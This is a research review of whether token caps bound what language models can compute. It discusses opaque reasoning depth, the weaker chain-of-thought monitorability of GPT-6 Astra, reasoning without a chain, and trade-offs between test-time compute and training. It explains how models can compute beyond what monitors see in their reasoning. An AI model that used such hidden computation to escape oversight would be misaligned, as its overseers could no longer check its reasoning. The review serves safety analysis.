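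Engels and colleagues calculated two bounds on DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth. Between rounds, the model passes on its draft tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens. If these vectors are unreadable, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model DiffusionGemma is based on. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B. They favour the lower figure because limiting each vector to the eight most likely tokens didn't reduce the model's benchmark scores. Sheffield and colleagues classify the model as having high depth because blends of tokens don't count as readable under their rules.

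This disagreement doesn't affect what a token limit bounds, because the total serial depth for a block of 256 tokens is at most about 608,000 either way. Gemma 4 26B A4B could perform up to 5.4 million dependent operations while writing 256 tokens, so a token limit restricts serial computation more tightly for the diffusion model.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the news outlet The Information, citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (cited in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. But *AI experts worry OpenAI's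 Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming more fragile for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture, and promised more details later. Hashim points out that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls preserving such monitoring a core goal. It doesn't mention loops or depth.

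If Pachocki's figure refers to depth per token, a cap of 100,000 tokens allows Astra at most as much serial computation as 200,000 tokens would have allowed GPT-4. That increase is small compared with what 1,000 latent steps could add. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and OpenAI hasn't published the depth of GPT-4 or of the models between it and Astra. Sheffield and colleagues think those later models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. At the usual pace, depth would take three or four years to double.

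Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. The distinction does not matter for a token limit, because both designs do the same amount of serial computation per token.

Astra's token use doesn't show its depth either. Raschka found that Astra needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach a given accuracy. Deeper passes could explain this, but so could better training. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and nobody has attributed that difference to loops. Whatever the reason Astra needs fewer tokens, a token cap that kept Sol below some level of performance might not keep Astra below it.

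## Experiments that take the chain of thought away

If a model's success on a task depends on the serial steps in its chain of thought, its accuracy should fall sharply when the chain is removed. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculated how far it should fall in *Ceiling of a Task* and compared the prediction with the accuracy of trained models. Other researchers have measured how much the strongest models can still do when they must answer immediately, and that amount is growing.

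### The task ceiling

A task ceiling is the best accuracy that any constant-depth computation can reach on a task. For inputs of length $n$, He and colleagues define it as

$$\text{ceiling}_n(d,s) = \max_{C}\ \Pr\left[C(x) = y(x)\right],$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct answer to a random input $x$, and $C$ ranges over all circuits of the TC0 kind with depth at most $d$ and at most $n^s$ gates. The definition needs these limits because a circuit of unlimited size could store the answer to every input of a given length.

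Most theorems about single passes rule out only perfect performance, whereas a ceiling limits average accuracy. He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of constant-depth circuits gets every input right. Such circuits might still be right nearly all the time.
- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed amount on all sufficiently long inputs.
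- It is maximally serial if the ceiling falls to the accuracy of guessing.

Tracking five objects can be serial to any of these degrees, depending on the instructions. If each instruction is chosen at random from the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce (the group A5), the ceiling is 1/60, no better than guessing, so the task is maximally serial. If the instructions are drawn from all 120 rearrangements, the ceiling is still 1/60, but blind guessing gives only 1/120. A circuit can do better than blind guessing because counting the instructions that amount to an odd number of swaps rules out half of the possible answers. If nearly every list contains at most three instructions that move anything, a circuit can find those three and combine them, so the ceiling approaches 1, although some rare lists remain too hard.

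The two values of 1/60 depend on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If they do, randomising the list shows that a single pass can't be right more than half the time. He and colleagues strengthen that argument for A5. When a circuit is right only slightly more than 1/60 of the time, its most common answer may be wrong, but its errors follow the same pattern for every list, and only the true answer fits that pattern. Even a tiny advantage over 1/60 would therefore make it possible to build a constant-depth circuit that is always right, which would contradict the conjecture.

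### Necessity, Depth and Locality

He et al. prove three theorems about what a transformer can do at test time, however it was trained. The first, Necessity, is that a model can't exceed the constant-depth ceiling if its chain is replaced with text that doesn't depend on what the chain contained, such as filler tokens or a restatement of the question. The answer then comes from a constant-depth step that produces the replacement, followed by one forward pass, and the two together still have constant depth. The same reasoning covers any fixed number of passes, including a fixed number of latent steps.

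The Depth theorem concerns whether a simpler procedure could write the chain. Let $\eta$ be the average distance between the model's chains and those of some constant-depth imitator, measured as the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of chains. Then

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{ceiling} \leq \eta.$$

If a model is right 90% of the time on the A5 task, $\eta$ must be at least 0.88 for long lists, so no constant-depth procedure comes close to imitating it. This also means that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens that works at every length, though training can still remove unnecessary wording.

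Locality follows because the model needs only one more pass after it finishes the chain. A constant-depth circuit that reads the input and the chain could therefore be right at least as often as the model, so all the serial work must have happened in the chain. This means that a model grading another model's reasoning in a single pass can check a chain only if each step follows easily from the input and a few earlier steps.

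### Small transformers without their chains

To test the theorems, He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 instructions. Models that had learned to write a running result were right every time on the A5 task. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a template cut their accuracy to 1.5–1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models also trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer scored 71–80% on lists of 32 instructions with a chain and 1.4–1.9% with a replacement.

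These numbers match the prediction, but the models also fell to chance on tasks with a ceiling of 1, such as adding numbers modulo 60. A model that has learned to read its answer off a chain of thought fails without one, even when the task doesn't require a chain. Failure after the chain is erased therefore doesn't show by itself that a task is serial.

Models that learned to answer without a chain provide a better test. They could still add up 128 numbers in the remainder task, but on A5 they failed once the list was too long for their depth. Accuracy collapsed at 16 instructions with two layers and at 64 with four, while a model with eight layers was still right 89% of the time at 64. On longer lists, the models with two, four and eight layers could track roughly the first 8, 30 and 110 instructions. Each model tracked far more instructions than it had layers, so the models must have been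 combining instructions in parallel.

Some failures came from training rather than the architecture. In another task with a ceiling of 1, models without a chain of thought reached only 25%. He and colleagues also trained models to write only some of the running results, so that each token had to account for several instructions. None of these models did better than chance, even though a four-layer model can combine about 30 instructions in one pass.

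### Erasing the chains of open reasoning models

He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters a verbal version of the A5 task. An object has 60 possible orientations, and the prompt states how each rotation changes each orientation. With its full chain of thought, the largest model named the final orientation correctly 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model exceeded 3%. The models did equally badly without a chain on the two tasks whose ceiling is 1, and a specially trained two-layer transformer can track eight instructions in one pass. These low scores therefore reflect what the models had learned, and are far below what an architecture of their size allows.

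The researchers then tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, and on two years of AIME, a harder American school competition. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13–33% of those problems without it, and Qwen3-32B solved the most. On AIME, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points for the 2024 problems and 69 for the 2025 problems.

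Changes that kept part of the chain gave more detail:

| What Qwen3-32B kept of its chain (AIME 2024) | Accuracy | Problems whose answer already appeared in the kept part |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13% | 16% |
| First 50% | 33% | 38% |
| First 75% | 60% | 68% |

The model was right about as often as the answer had already been written out, so it could rarely finish a problem without writing out the rest. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model. Shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, even though 33–45% of the shuffled chains still contained the answer. These results fit the Locality theorem, but nobody knows the ceiling of either benchmark. The large losses show how much these models rely on their chains, and a model with better training might rely on them less.

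### Predicting which benchmarks need a chain

Kurtulush tested whether the idea of serial depth predicts where a chain of thought helps, and registered the hypotheses before collecting most of the data. Three open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered five benchmarks, once with a chain of up to 2,048 tokens and once with room for little more than the answer. Kurtulush expected the chain to help a lot on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and moderately on the programming benchmark HumanEval. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge, Kurtulush expected it to make no difference or do harm.

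A chain of thought raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on mathematics and by 0 to 4.6 points on the knowledge questions. The prediction that it would lower accuracy on MMLU was wrong. On HumanEval, it raised the 32B model's score by 23 points and the 8B model's by 9, but lowered the 7B model's by 29, which Kurtulush does not explain.

The pattern within a single benchmark is more persuasive because the problems are all of one kind. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the 32B model without a chain of thought solved 54% of the problems that needed one calculation and 7% of those that needed seven or more. With a chain, it solved 98% and 93%, though only 14 problems needed seven or more calculations. Memorised answers don't explain the benefit of the chain, which was still 60 to 65 percentage points when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems.

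However, the experiment's link to complexity theory is weak. Kurtulush labelled the mathematics benchmarks "P-complete", meaning among the hardest problems in P, but that term applies to families of problems whose size can grow without limit, and a GSM8K problem takes two to eight steps. When another language model classified the questions, its labels agreed poorly with Kurtulush's. Many of the knowledge questions may also have been in the models' training data. A chain of thought adds both serial steps and total computation, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

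### Time horizons without a chain

To compare models across many kinds of task, researchers use a no-CoT time horizon, where CoT stands for chain of thought. This is the human working time of tasks that a model solves half the time when it must answer without a chain. The method comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person, then fit the curve

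$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\ln t + b)}}$$

to the model's success rate $p$ on tasks of human time $t$. The horizon is the time at which the curve passes 50%.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, measured models' time horizons on easy competition mathematics without chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every nine months. The human times were Opus 4.5's own estimates of how long a typical AIME participant would need.

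Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended the work to 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, knowledge, tool use and safety-related tasks. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). For some benchmarks they used recorded times for people working with a calculator, pencil and paper. For others they ran small trials, and for the rest they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7, which they gave examples of real human times. They estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. They also estimated that horizons had doubled every 373 days, with an interval of 167 to 691 days.

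They also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempted each question eight times, and they used the length of its shortest successful chain of thought as the question's difficulty. Without writing any reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved half of the questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and that token count had doubled every 437 days. This measure doesn't depend on guesses about how long humans would take, and it applies directly to token limits. A cap of 1,000 reasoning tokens that stopped o3-mini from solving a problem might not stop GPT-5.5, even if GPT-5.5 wrote no reasoning.

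METR's horizon for software tasks that agents do with a chain of thought had doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast as the horizon without one. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends separated after GPT-4, and they think this is because most later progress came from written reasoning. Doubling times also varied by domain, from 246 to 387 days, a range that includes Greenblatt's nine months for mathematics.

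Ward and colleagues consider their horizons a lower bound on what models can work out without visible reasoning, because reasoning models have little practice at answering immediately. But some of the questions test recall, so a model can pass them without much reasoning. The trend is also less certain when estimated only from measured human times, with a doubling time of 349 days and an interval that extends to more than five years.

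### GPT-6 Astra

Ward and colleagues' central forecast was a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra probably passed that. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports its results on 37 of the benchmarks. Instructions told the model to give its final answer as the very first token, and it used no hidden reasoning tokens. It scored at least as high as GPT-5.5 on 33 benchmarks, and on average 19.5 percentage points higher. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

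| Task, without a chain | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a series of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 pattern puzzles | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 pattern puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Computing a hash | 4 | 20 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

The researchers used a different prompt for Astra, so a little of the improvement could come from elicitation.

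These scores were hard to turn into a horizon because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the set had too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The fitted curve was nearly flat, passing 80% at one minute and 50% only at two and a half hours, with an interval that ran far beyond the longest tasks in the set. To get a usable number, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the horizon to 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks with too little variation in scores gave 9 minutes. Overall, they judged the horizon to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

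In the discussion of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, one reader objected that the imaginary failures largely determine the result. Astra might well succeed on some two-hour tasks, and if its success doesn't fall steadily as tasks get longer, it has no well-defined horizon. The objection seems right. The estimate is 1.6 hours with one imaginary benchmark of 32-hour tasks, but 13 minutes with 20 imaginary benchmarks that start at one hour. On the benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, Astra's horizon ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a task that involves spotting sabotage by an AI agent. The increase over GPT-5.5 is much better established than any single estimate of Astra's horizon.

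Astra still fails on some questions that would take a well-informed person less than two minutes. One question requires the model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy was 70%. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, accuracy fell to 20%. Each extra fact to recall made failure more likely, as one would expect of a model with a limited number of steps per pass.

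### What filler tokens add

Filler tokens, which add parallel computation but almost no serial steps, help some models. Without a chain of thought, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of easy competition problems, and 51% when the prompt ended by counting from 1 to 300. Rows of dots, meaningless Latin and repeating the problem worked about as well. The wording around the filler made almost no difference, which suggests that the benefit came from the tokens themselves.

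*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a larger effect for Astra. Counting to 500 raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 12 points from 77%, and counting to 1,000 did no better. Other tasks improved less, and accuracy at computing a hash, which is highly serial, rose 4.5 points from 20%. On one set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, a short run of filler lowered accuracy by 14 points.

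These gains don't conflict with the Necessity theorem, which allows filler to help up to the ceiling. Trained models are often far below any ceiling, and the extra positions let them do more side calculations at once.

### Why scores can rise under a proved ceiling

He and colleagues write that training can never produce a model that keeps its accuracy on a maximally serial task without reasoning. This is true only for inputs above a certain length, which depends on the model's depth and size. In their own small transformers, for example, the number of instructions a model could track rose from about 8 with two layers to about 110 with eight. The theorem does not give this number for a deployed model.

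Most tasks people care about have a limited size. A standard sudoku grid has 81 cells, and a competition problem may need ten or twenty steps. For such tasks, the best possible accuracy in one pass could be close to 1. A model's actual accuracy depends on whether its layers have learned to retrieve the right facts, combine steps in parallel and recognise shortcuts, all of which training can improve. Adding layers, or running the same ones several times, also raises the limit on what the model can do in one pass. Astra's scores alone don't show which of these made the difference.

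How well a model performs under a ban on reasoning tokens therefore depends on the model. GPT-5.5 would have solved 39% of competition mathematics problems under such a ban, while Astra, a few months later, would have solved 77%, or nearly 90% with filler in the prompt.

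## Experiments that vary one model's reasoning budget

Banning the chain of thought tests only one end of the range of reasoning budgets. Other experiments keep a model's weights fixed and vary how long it reasons or how many times it tries. Some of the results look like the upper limit on capability that a safety argument needs. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The model solved 0.3% of them with a limit of 4,000 tokens, 34% with 16,000 and 79% with 64,000.

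But at 4,000 tokens, almost every response hit the limit before the model gave an answer, so the score doesn't show what the model had worked out by then.

### Stopping a chain, or forcing it to continue

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. When the model reaches its limit, the software inserts the marker that normally ends its reasoning, and the model answers from its unfinished reasoning. To make the model reason for longer, the software replaces that marker with the word "Wait" whenever the model writes it.

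With a 4,000-token budget, forcing Qwen3.5-4B to answer raised its accuracy by 56 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by only 9 points on AIME. The model had often found the answer to the science questions but kept reasoning, whereas it mostly hadn't solved the AIME problems yet.

Forcing a model to continue reasoning has achieved less. Muennighoff and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model went from 15 to 17 correct answers on the 30 AIME problems of 2024. The gains levelled off after about six interventions, and too many could trap the model in a repetitive loop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that the rise in accuracy with longer reasoning came mainly from cutting chains short, so such a curve mostly measures how much accuracy a model loses when it is interrupted. When "Wait" was added repeatedly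 to make the model continue, accuracy rose with the fourth addition and fell with the fifth.

Asking for a certain length didn't work well either. The model couldn't count its tokens reliably, and when the prompt limited the number of reasoning steps, it wrote longer steps.

### Training a model to work within a limit

Training can teach a model to keep to a length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in each prompt and used reinforcement learning with the reward

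$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n\rvert,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model writes. A correct answer earns 1, and missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model was off by about 3% on mathematics and 20–40% on other subjects. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, it scored 20–25 points higher than its parent model did with budget forcing. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kind of training in a larger model, with targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

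So a model's score at a small budget depends partly on whether it has practised working within one. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar effect when developers cap the length of training responses to save money. Their table of AIME accuracy, in per cent, includes these figures for Qwen3.5-4B before and after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens:

| Token limit in the test | Before training | After training |
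|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.3 | 22.7 |
| 8,000 | 9.2 | 50.4 |
| 16,000 | 34.2 | 56.5 |
| 32,000 | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| 64,000 | 78.8 | 56.5 |

Responses that hit the cap received no reward, so the model learned to reason briefly. After training, it gained nothing from budgets above 16,000 tokens. Adding "Wait" didn't recover the lost performance in a version trained with a 4,000-token cap. Gemma and Nemotron models showed the same pattern. The loss was smaller on other tasks. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the Qwen model trained with an 8,000-token cap scored within a point of the original model at the largest budget while writing about a fifth as many tokens.

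Judging a proposed ceiling requires both columns. The original model's results alone might suggest that 8,000 tokens would hold it to 9% on AIME, but further training raised that to 50%. The trained model's flat curve might suggest that it could never score above 56.5%, although nearly the same weights had reached 79%.

### Many attempts and a checker

A user can also use the budget for separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 1\%$, this probability is about 63% for 100 attempts and reaches 95% at 299 attempts.

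*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. GPT 5.6 Sol now solves more than 80% of the related SWE-bench Verified in one attempt.

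Repeated attempts with a weaker model can also cost less than a single attempt with a stronger one. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The stronger model therefore might not be the better choice under a spending cap.

The formula works for a single problem if the model samples each attempt independently, but not for a benchmark average, because $p$ differs between problems. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. It would have solved 86% with 10,000 attempts if its chance had been 0.02% on every problem, so its chance on most of them must have been much lower. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts.

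Attempts also may not be independent. If a scaffold starts them all from the same mistaken summary, they may all fail. Outside a test, a failed attempt may change the conditions for the next one, as when a failed break-in alerts a system's defenders.

Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the correct one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time, but they wouldn't help a person who can't tell which guess is right. Brown and colleagues found a large gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it on the MATH benchmark. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% to 98.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A majority vote won't select a correct answer that appears only once in a thousand attempts, and when either a vote or a reward model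 (a model trained to score answers) chose the final answer, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Proof checkers and software tests avoid most of this difficulty, though tests are sometimes wrong too. For 35 of 122 programming problems, the official tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

### Search guided by a verifier

A verifier, a model or program that scores solutions, can also guide a solution as it is being written. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained a verifier to estimate after each step how likely a solution was to reach the correct answer. In their beam search, a version of Google's PaLM 2 writes several possible first steps, the software keeps the highest-scoring ones, and the model continues each of them in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

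At small budgets, beam search did much better than choosing the best of several finished solutions, but its advantage shrank at larger budgets and often reversed. On the easier questions, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, because it found solutions that the verifier overrated, including some padded with repetitive steps and others only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues could nearly beat choosing the best of several solutions with a quarter of the computation by using a suitable method for each level of difficulty. But on the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made much progress, even with enough computation for 256 attempts.

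These results come from a 2023 model that needed special training to check or revise its work. Later research still finds that checking matters. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that methods with access to a verifier or reward use extra computation better than methods without one. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) examines how often to check. Checking every step can eliminate wrong approaches earlier, but checking each solution then takes more computation. A cap on the main model's output tokens does not limit the verifier's computation.

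### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, so a model's score at a large reasoning budget may not be the most it could achieve at a smaller one. In one task, the prompt states that someone has an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, and 85–90% of the time with long reasoning. With irrelevant Python code in place of the probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more resistant to these distractions, but tended to overcomplicate easy questions that resembled famous paradoxes.

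Gema and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. In the first, they asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. In the second, they let the models choose how much to reason, drew five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The effect was larger with the second method. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, a drop that didn't appear when the researchers set the budget.

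That comparison can't establish that length caused the errors, because a model that starts badly may write more as it tries to recover. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same pattern when they resampled responses until one fit a token limit. Responses were right more often with a limit of 4,000 tokens than with a limit of 8,000, apparently because short responses tended to come from attempts that started well. Getting a response under 3,500 tokens took 655 tries on average, so each one required far more computation than its length suggests.

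The drops under set budgets are better evidence that extra reasoning can do harm, but Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke such harm. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. In another task, models predicting students' grades gave increasing weight to irrelevant details as they reasoned, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

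Training can also reduce the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound. Its accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers, accuracy rose with longer reasoning and peaked at 77.1% with only 35–40 tokens.

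Raising the cap on reasoning tokens can't worsen the best result available to a model, because a limit of 64,000 tokens still allows a chain of 500. However, evaluators who run a model only at its maximum budget may miss things it does better with a smaller one.

### How much inference replaces how much training

Since both training and reasoning improve performance, developers can trade one for the other. Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, using Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes and varied how many positions they searched before each move. With ten times more training computation, a network could play equally well with about 15 times less search, until there was no search left to remove.

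Villalobos and Atkinson extended the comparison to language models in 2023, looking at methods such as repeated sampling and chain of thought. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each method can cut training or inference compute by about a factor of 10 in exchange for a somewhat larger increase in the other. They estimated that saving this much training compute takes 10 to 100 times more inference compute. Where answers are easy to check, they thought that a million times more inference might save a factor of 1,000 in training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* reports that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. The tradeoff is usually limited to a few factors of 10, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*.

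A newer estimate comes from a fellowship run by the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) asked whether limits on training compute would still work if models reasoned for longer. The post, which doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views, concludes that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about $10^{1.4}$, or 25, times more inference compute.

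The post's own example gives a smaller number. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about $10^{24}$ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as much needed 111,300. The ratio is

$$\frac{1{,}600{,}000}{111{,}300} \approx 14.4 \approx 10^{1.16}.$$

This is very close to Jones's 15, though the agreement may be a coincidence. Ruiloba Portilla compared groups of different models, whose training data and methods also differed, and had to estimate the training computation of most of the closed ones. The ratio also measures tokens rather than computation, and smaller models use less computation per token. If the models' parameter counts grew with the square root of training computation, a common rule for training efficiently, a model trained with a tenth of the computation would use about a third as much per token. Cutting training computation by a factor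 of 10 would then require only about 4.6 times as much inference computation.

No single rate holds for every task. Ruiloba Portilla also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which used nine times as much training computation. On the science programming benchmark SciCode, the larger model gained about five times as much from additional reasoning as the smaller one, but on tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. The analysis leaves out repeated sampling, so it probably understates what inference can do where a checker is available.

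Snell and colleagues show that the better choice also depends on how much people will use the model. They compared a small model that did extra work on each question with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The larger model costs 14 times more to train and 14 times more per token. If both have the same total budget, the smaller one can multiply its inference by

$$14 + \frac{3 \times 13}{R},$$

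where $R$ is the number of tokens it would otherwise write over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. With $R = 0.16$, the small model can do about 258 times as much work per question, and with $R = 22$ only about 16 times as much. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions when $R$ was low. The larger one did better on hard questions or when $R$ was high.

A fixed token cap limits models less as their training increases, because training can replace inference. If Ruiloba Portilla's example is typical, ten times more training lets a model reach the same score with a fourteenth of the tokens. A cap of 100,000 tokens that kept one model just below a given score would then have to fall to about 7,000 to keep a successor with ten times the training below it. Better training methods and data would lower the required cap further.

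### Chess without search

Chess shows how far this replacement can go. Strong chess programs traditionally examine huge numbers of continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to judge moves without examining any continuations.

The chess program Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. A transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers then learned to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer makes one forward pass for each legal move, usually about 30, and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

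In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the model reached grandmaster level, with an Elo rating of 2895 (Elo is the standard measure of playing strength). It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 95.6% for DeepMind's AlphaZero with search. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle score, since few of the positions were in the model's training data. The model did get a little help from search. When all its best moves seemed certain to win, it used Stockfish to avoid switching between winning plans.

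Only an extremely tight limit on computation per move would have stopped this model from playing well, because most of the computation had already been done to prepare its training data. General-purpose language models have also been growing less dependent on computation at inference, as GPT-6 Astra's large gain on chess puzzles without a chain of thought shows.

But the transformer didn't match Stockfish, the program it had learned from. In a tournament between programs, the transformer was rated 2299, while Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2711. Search also helps networks that already play well without it. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, was rated 2418 when it chose moves with its value network alone and 2858 when it also ran 400 search simulations per move. By the standard Elo formula, the version without search would score about 7% of the points against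 the version with it.

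## Evaluations of agents at budgets up to 100 million tokens

An agent that repairs software can use thousands of times as many tokens as a model that answers one competition problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published much of the evidence on how scores change at budgets this large. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post about joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators usually allowed. Many earlier models soon stopped improving as they used more tokens, so a larger budget mostly made the test more expensive.

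### One protocol for seven benchmarks

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at whether the same was true outside cybersecurity. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, in which an agent carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer
- SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real problems from software projects
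- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, in which a model answers medical questions and another model grades the answers against doctors' criteria

The study also includes data that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests. Ten models attempted a set of 71 short exercises, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The whole study covers 12 models.

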